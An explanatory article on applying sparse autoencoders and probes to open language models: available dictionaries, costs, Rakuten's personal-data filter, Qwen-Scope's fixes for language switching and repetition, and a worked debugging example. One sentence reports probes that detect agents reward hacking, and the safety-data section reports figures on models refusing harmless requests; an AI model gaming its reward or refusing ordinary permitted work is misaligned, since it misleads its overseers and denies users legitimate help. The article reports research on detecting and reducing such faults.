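Goodfire offered a commercial service for open models called Ember, which it introduced as the first hosted interpretability API (a service that other programs can call). Ember supported Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. In a February 2026 note on *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its SAE demo and API. The SAEs remained available because Balsam, McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*,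 had released them for anyone to run.

Goodfire now offers Silico, which its *Build AI models the way you write software* describes as a workspace for training and debugging models, with an agent that plans and runs experiments. It can, for example, look for predictions that rest on accidental patterns in the data. Companies have to request access, and the product is aimed at those that train or fine-tune models. Verdantix, a research firm, lists a macOS download for individual researchers and a version that companies can run on their own infrastructure. Neither is much use to a developer who only writes prompts for somebody else's model. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, two of Goodfire's founders explain why they shifted their research from SAEs to the geometry of activations.

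Neuronpedia is the nearest thing to a public service for latents, and all its functions are available through an API. Developers can search more than 50 million latents and other directions by label, run their own text through some models to see which latents activate, and steer model outputs. It covers only open models, and not every function works for every dictionary. In June 2026, for example, visitors could browse the *Qwen-Scope* latents but could not run text through them. A company with confidential customer messages would probably have to run the SAE itself anyway.

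### Ready-made dictionaries

A developer with open weights may not need to train anything. These are some of the collections on Neuronpedia.

| Collection | Models covered |
|---|---|
| *Qwen-Scope* (Alibaba) | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B-A3B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B, 27B and 35B-A3B |
| Gemma Scope 2 (Google DeepMind), with transcoders | Gemma 3 |
| Gemma Scope (Google DeepMind) | Gemma 2 |
| Llama Scope (Fudan University) | Llama 3.1 8B and a DeepSeek-R1 model built on Llama 8B |
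| Goodfire's SAE | Llama 3.3 70B |
| David Chanin's SAEs | Gemma 4, Qwen3.5, Olmo 3 7B, Qwen2.5 7B |
| Andy Arditi's SAEs | gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model |

The site's list of models is longer, but some of those models have no SAEs, only other tools such as the Jacobian lens. A developer should therefore check that an SAE exists for the layer they need in the exact model version they use. In *Qwen-Scope*, for example, only the SAEs for the 27B model were trained on an assistant version.

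The terms of use for *Qwen-Scope* prohibit using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities". It is unclear whether this covers a shop that suppresses a latent in its support assistant, so a commercial developer would need legal advice or a different feature dictionary.

Open-source software provides most of the code developers need. Neuronpedia points to three tools: SAELens, a library that supports several SAE designs; NNsight, which Neuronpedia uses to run many of its models; and Circuit Tracer, which produces attribution graphs.

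### The cost of one layer and of all of them

Qwen3-8B has 36 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, and *Qwen-Scope* provides 65,536 latents per layer. The encoder needs one weight for every pairing of a latent with one of the 4,096 numbers, and so does the decoder:

2 × 65,536 × 4,096 ≈ 537 million weights

All 36 SAEs together have about 19 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself. At two bytes per weight, they take up 39 gigabytes, compared with about 16 for the model. A single SAE takes up 1.1 gigabytes, so it fits easily alongside the model.

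The computation needed to run SAEs follows the same pattern. Encoding one token takes 268 million multiplications, one for each encoder weight, while the model itself needs about 8 billion. Reading one layer therefore adds about 3% to the computation, but reading all 36 more than doubles it. A developer who knows which layer matters can run an SAE on every message with little extra computation.

Training an SAE is harder because of the amount of data. One activation takes 8,192 bytes, so a billion tokens take about 8.2 terabytes at one layer and 295 terabytes across all 36. A developer can avoid storing the activations by training the SAE while the model runs, but then has to run the model again for each new attempt. Logs of latents are much smaller. If each token has 50 active latents, and each latent takes two bytes for its index and two for its value, a token takes 200 bytes and a billion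 tokens take 0.2 terabytes.

The latents also need labels. If a language model reads 1,000 tokens of examples for each label, labeling one layer takes about 66 million tokens and labeling all the layers takes 2.4 billion. A developer investigating a single fault can get by with labeling the few dozen latents the search finds.

Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes how the company collected activations from a much larger model, Kimi K2 Thinking, which has about a trillion parameters. The activations came from one layer, covered 3 billion tokens, and took up about 33 terabytes after compression. Collecting them at 100 tokens per second would have taken almost a year, so the engineers modified SGLang, a program for running large models quickly. Because SGLang mixes tokens from many texts and splits long texts into pieces, the engineers had to record which text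 and position each activation came from. They also copied the activations off the processors in the background to avoid slowing the model down.

Each group of eight processors handled 14,000 tokens per second, and ten groups finished in about six hours. The total was about 480 processor-hours, not counting training or labelling. Because the text already existed, the model could process many tokens at once, which is much faster than generating text. Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used it to steer the model's written reasoning while the model worked on code.

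For smaller models, Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough to train a sparse autoencoder. The activations for fifty million tokens from one layer of Qwen3-8B would take up only 0.4 terabytes. But Ghosh and colleagues' comparison of training runs suggests that a dictionary trained on few tokens may reconstruct activations well even though most of its latents would change with more training.

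### Rakuten's filter for personal data

One of the few reported uses of latents in a commercial product is at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Google DeepMind mentioned this study, by Nguyen and colleagues, as an apparent exception to the success of simpler probes. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* explains that customers write to Rakuten's AI agent in English and Japanese. The company wanted to find and remove names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in these messages before any further processing. Missing one was worse than raising a false alarm. For privacy reasons, Goodfire had no access to real messages and could train the filter only on invented ones.

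The filter does not read the activations of the agent's main model. It passes each message to a *sidecar*, a smaller model that runs alongside the main one:

1. The software cuts the message into pieces of up to 128 tokens, with some overlap.
2. Llama 3.1 8B reads each piece, and the software takes the activations after layer 12.
3. An SAE with 32,768 latents, trained on English and Japanese web text, encodes each activation.
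4. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, marks each token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none.

A sidecar works even if the main model is closed, because the filter examines only the message's content. For the same reason, it can't reveal a flaw in the main model.

On real messages, the SAE probe detected more of the personal data than classifiers trained on the raw activations, whose performance dropped much more from invented messages to real ones. It also beat *attention probes*, which learn how heavily to weight each token. It did better as well when Goodfire deliberately mislabelled some of the training data. Kantamneni's group, however, had found that SAEs gave no benefit on average when labels were wrong or the test data differed from the training data.

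When Goodfire prompted the sidecar model, Llama 3.1 8B, to find the personal data, its F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, was 51%. The SAE probe on the same model scored 96%. But the probe had learned from labelled examples and the prompted model had not, so the gap doesn't show how much the SAE contributed. DeBERTa, a considerably smaller language model, is a fairer comparison because Goodfire fine-tuned it on the same task. It matched the SAE probe when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat it when covering half of them was enough.

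Prompting larger models worked about as well as the probe but cost about 10 times as much with GPT-5 Mini and about 500 times as much with Claude Opus 4.1. The probe is cheaper because it uses a small model, and a probe on raw activations would save the same amount.

Goodfire was surprised that the SAE outperformed the other probes and suggests several reasons. The shift from invented to real messages may have been unusually large. The dictionary had only 8 latents per dimension, where most earlier studies used 32, which may have reduced splitting. The task was to classify tokens, not whole texts, and much of the data was in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 8B does not officially support. Raw activations worked better on English-only data, which fits the explanation about Japanese and means that a company with only English-speaking customers might gain nothing from the SAE. Show notes for a 2026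 podcast with two Goodfire employees, *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, also list personal data among the tasks where latents sometimes do worse than raw activations.

Goodfire argues for probes over fine-tuning because a developer can attach many probes to one sidecar. Each new detector takes little training, adds almost nothing to the running cost and leaves the others unchanged. These advantages apply with or without an SAE. An SAE also gives a detector labelled inputs, which a developer can read to see whether the detector relies on an accidental pattern. Goodfire says that the latents in Rakuten's filter are very interpretable but has not published the evidence.

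### Probes, training data and medicine

Goodfire has also used probes to monitor agents. Its *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and probes that detect it with little enough computation to run in real time. The podcast with Goodfire's founders describes a proof of concept that combines probes with reinforcement learning to make a model hallucinate less. Probes usually do best when developers know which fault they want to detect, as they did in both cases.

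Developers who fine-tune a model can also search the training data for the source of a fault. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models' training data and code, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. The work concerned preference training, in which a model learns from better and worse answers. Developers rarely have the data used to train a model they download, but they do have their own fine-tuning data.

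Medical uses are still at the research stage. Ahsan and Wallace studied racial bias using latents from a general language model, with mixed results from steering. Other work uses specialized models. AI Engineer's *AI interpretability and model research tools* lists a Mayo Clinic resource on gene variants that draws on the internals of a genomic model, and describes its contents as research outputs, not diagnoses.

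### A cure for unwanted language switching

The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* reports the widest range of uses in model development: steering, comparing benchmarks, preparing data, and further training. The most detailed example concerns models that slip into another language mid-answer.

Suppressing a Chinese latent during generation can prevent slips into Chinese, as in the team's steering example, but the developer has to intervene at every token. The team wanted to change the model itself instead. Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on correct answers, without examples of slips marked as wrong, and slips are too rare for the model to learn much from them.

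The team found that the Chinese latent's value rose gradually over the tokens before the first Chinese one. When the researchers subtracted its direction just before the switch, switching became rarer. Subtracting the latent for an unrelated language had almost no effect. The latent therefore gave an early signal that training could use:

1. For each latent, take its average value on text in the unwanted language and subtract its average on other languages. The latents with the highest results are the ones to suppress.
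2. Measure each chosen latent's usual value α on every other language.
3. During fine-tuning, penalize the latent on text in those languages whenever it exceeds that value:

loss = ordinary loss + λ × max(0, f − α)

Here f is the latent's value before the SAE sets inactive latents to zero, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The team sums the penalty over all the chosen latents. Because f can be negative, the threshold α can be too. If a Chinese latent usually has the value −1 on English text and rises to −0.4, it incurs a penalty of 0.6 even though it is still inactive, whereas with a threshold of zero it would incur none.

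The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the wrong language after training on the larger of two datasets. The team also tried a simpler alternative, the plain penalty.

| Model and unwanted language | Ordinary fine-tuning | Plain penalty | SAE penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, Chinese | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Russian | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Korean | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
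| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, Russian | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B, Korean | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

On the smaller model, the SAE penalty was clearly best for Chinese. On the 8B model, it barely beat the plain penalty for Chinese, with a rate of 66 slips per 10,000 answers instead of 70, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for Korean is much more convincing. The team also compared its method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, but some of the percentage changes it reports for GRPO on the 8B model do not match the rates beside them.

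The team says that the method preserved the models' other abilities, which is roughly right. However, the 8B model trained on the smaller dataset scored 50.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 52.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Its score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, was 39.6, compared with 42.5. The plain penalty had a similar effect on MMLU but reduced the HellaSwag score further, to 34.5.

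### Teaching a model not to repeat itself

Some models get stuck repeating the same text. The Qwen team found latents whose activity rose as a token recurred, and confirmed by steering that these latents could cause or reduce repetition. But the same latents also fired when repetition was appropriate, such as when repeating the options in a multiple-choice question, so penalizing them could have damaged a useful ability.

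The team used the features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a group of answers to the same question and learns from their scores. They steered one answer in each group toward repetition, so this rare fault appeared regularly in training and received a low score. On three models, repetition fell faster and much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. An earlier attempt to steer toward good answers had failed because steering could not produce correct multi-step reasoning and sometimes made the text less fluent.

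As side effects, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 70.1 to 72.4 on a multilingual mathematics test and fell from 71.0 to 69.0 on a test of following instructions. The comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, making repetitive answers without an SAE, for instance by copying a sentence many times. Steered answers may be more like the model's real failures, but the experiment doesn't show whether this matters.

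### Filtering, writing and comparing data

The team also built a filter for toxic text in 13 languages. For each latent, it subtracted the share of clean texts on which the latent fired from the share of toxic texts on which it fired, and kept the latents with the largest differences. The filter flagged a text as toxic if any of these latents fired anywhere in it. In English, the best layer gave an F1 score above 0.90. With a tenth of the labelled examples, the filter kept about 99% of its performance. Latents chosen on English text worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and Amharic.

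This filter is simple to build and easy to inspect, but the team did not compare it with a probe trained on the same examples. Any single latent can trigger the filter, so adding latents can increase false positives, which limits how many are useful. If each of five latents wrongly fires on 2% of clean texts, independently of the others, the filter flags nearly 10% of clean texts.

One team also used a sparse autoencoder to find gaps in safety training. It looked for latents with safety-related labels that no example in a seed dataset activated. It then had a language model write prompts based on those labels and kept the prompts that activated the intended latent. Finally, it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on general instructions combined with different mixtures of safety data.

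| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 existing | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated without latents | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 existing, 4,000 generated from latents | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 existing | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The 8,000 latent-based examples did almost as well as 120,000. Accuracy here averages the results on harmful and harmless requests, and the whole improvement came from the model refusing fewer harmless ones. Slightly more harmful requests succeeded than with the other two sets of 8,000. On these figures, the latent-based data would suit a developer whose assistant refuses too many ordinary questions, but not one mainly worried about misuse.

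The fourth use is to compare test sets without running many models on them. The team listed every latent that was active on the last token of each question. About 63% of the latents for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also appeared for MATH, a harder set, but only 10% of those for MATH appeared for GSM8K. The team also built a measure based on how quickly new questions stopped activating new latents. Across 17 benchmarks, it had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how few questions were needed to rank models. The team's conclusion that a suite with MATH can drop GSM8K with little loss is somewhat overstated, because over a third of GSM8K's latents were missing from MATH and the team did not test a simple baseline such as shared vocabulary.

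An application developer could apply the same idea to real messages by looking for latents that often fire on customers' questions but never on the test set. These latents would suggest what the tests leave out. Someone would still have to read the questions, because the latents might only mark a new product name or a different writing style.

### A debugging session

This invented example uses the methods above. A shop runs the assistant version of Qwen3-8B on its own computers, and about 1% of the model's replies to English-speaking customers switch into Chinese.

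1. *Reproduce the fault.* The developer collects 4,000 replies and finds about 40 that contain Chinese. For each of these, the developer generates more replies to the same message until one stays in English. This gives 40 pairs with the same customer message.
2. *Try the cheap fixes.* An instruction to answer in the customer's language may be enough. If it isn't, a language detector can catch bad replies before they reach customers and have the model write new ones. Neither needs activations, but neither explains the fault.
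3. *Check that the SAE fits.* The available SAE comes from the base model. The developer runs it on replies from the shop's assistant and on ordinary web text in the base model, and compares the reconstruction errors. If the error on the assistant's replies is much larger, the latents may be missing what matters.
4. *Find suspects.* The developer records the latents over the 20 tokens before the first Chinese character, and at the same positions in the English replies. Including the Chinese characters themselves would produce latents that merely detect Chinese text. The list contains a latent for Chinese, as expected, and another that seems to fire on product codes.
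5. *Test the labels.* Rewordings and inserted tokens show that the second latent responds to a particular format of code used by one Chinese supplier. The fault may therefore depend on the supplier's product pages, which the shop pastes into the prompt.
6. *Edit the model.* The developer suppresses the Chinese latent on 4,000 new messages, adding back the SAE's error, and repeats the test with a latent for another language as a control. A fall from about 40 bad replies to 8 with the Chinese latent, and no change with the control, would show that its direction affects the switching. Customers who write in Chinese must still get replies in Chinese.
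7. *Test the cause and fix it.* The developer removes the supplier's codes from the prompts without editing any latents. If the slips disappear, cleaning up the product pages is a simpler and more lasting fix than steering. If they don't, the next place to look is the shop's fine-tuning data, where some English questions may have Chinese answers.

The 40 pairs would also be enough to calculate a steering direction for the sixth step without an SAE, and that method worked better in *CLaS-Bench*. The SAE was most useful in the fourth step, where it pointed to product codes before anyone had thought of them. A developer who sorted the bad replies by supplier might have noticed the same pattern.

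### Keeping an SAE up to date

An SAE describes one layer of one model, so any change to the model can make the SAE's latents less reliable. How much less reliable they become depends on the kind of change.

*Quantization*, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, adds small errors to the activations. If an activation h changes by δ, a latent with encoder weights w changes by w · δ before its threshold applies. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, if w has length one and the error's direction is random, this change is typically about ‖δ‖/64, because 64 is the square root of 4,096. An error of 5% of the activation's length would therefore change a latent by less than 0.1% of that length. If the activation consisted of 50 equally active latents at right angles, each would have a value of about 14% of that length, so only latents very close to the threshold would switch on or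 off. This calculation suggests that the effects are small, but they still need to be measured because real rounding errors may be less random.

Fine-tuning is riskier because it can move activations consistently in one direction. A change of the same size, pointing along a latent's encoder weights, would shift that latent's value by 5% of the activation's length, about a third of its usual value. The shift might be what a developer wants to detect, or it might trigger a filter on harmless text.

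Existing experiments give some reason to expect SAE latents to remain usable after modest fine-tuning. OpenAI's persona latents, from an SAE trained on the original GPT-4o, still worked for steering after the model was fine-tuned. The Qwen team's language penalty also used fixed latents while the model's weights were changing. But Smith and colleagues had to train their SAEs further on chat conversations to close part of the gap with probes, and Anthropic found that the effects of individual latents often changed during a full post-training run. Developers can't determine from these experiments how much fine-tuning a particular latent can withstand.

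A new model version usually needs a new SAE. Developers may not notice if they forget to replace the old one, because it will still run if the two versions' activations are the same size. For example, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have activations of 4,096 numbers, so an SAE for one will run on the other without any error message, but there is no reason to expect its directions to mean the same thing. After every change, developers should remeasure the reconstruction error and how often each latent in use fires on a fixed set of texts.

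The latents in the new SAE will have different numbers as well. In the Qwen team's steering example, the latent for Chinese was number 6,159, but in another dictionary that number could represent something unrelated. Some old latents may have no replacement, since even two SAEs for the same layer can differ in many of their latents. The developer has to set labels, thresholds and steering strengths again. A probe also needs retraining after an upgrade, but the developer can do that directly with the old labelled examples. With an SAE, those examples can only help to find the new latents, and the developer then has to repeat the checks done on the old ones.
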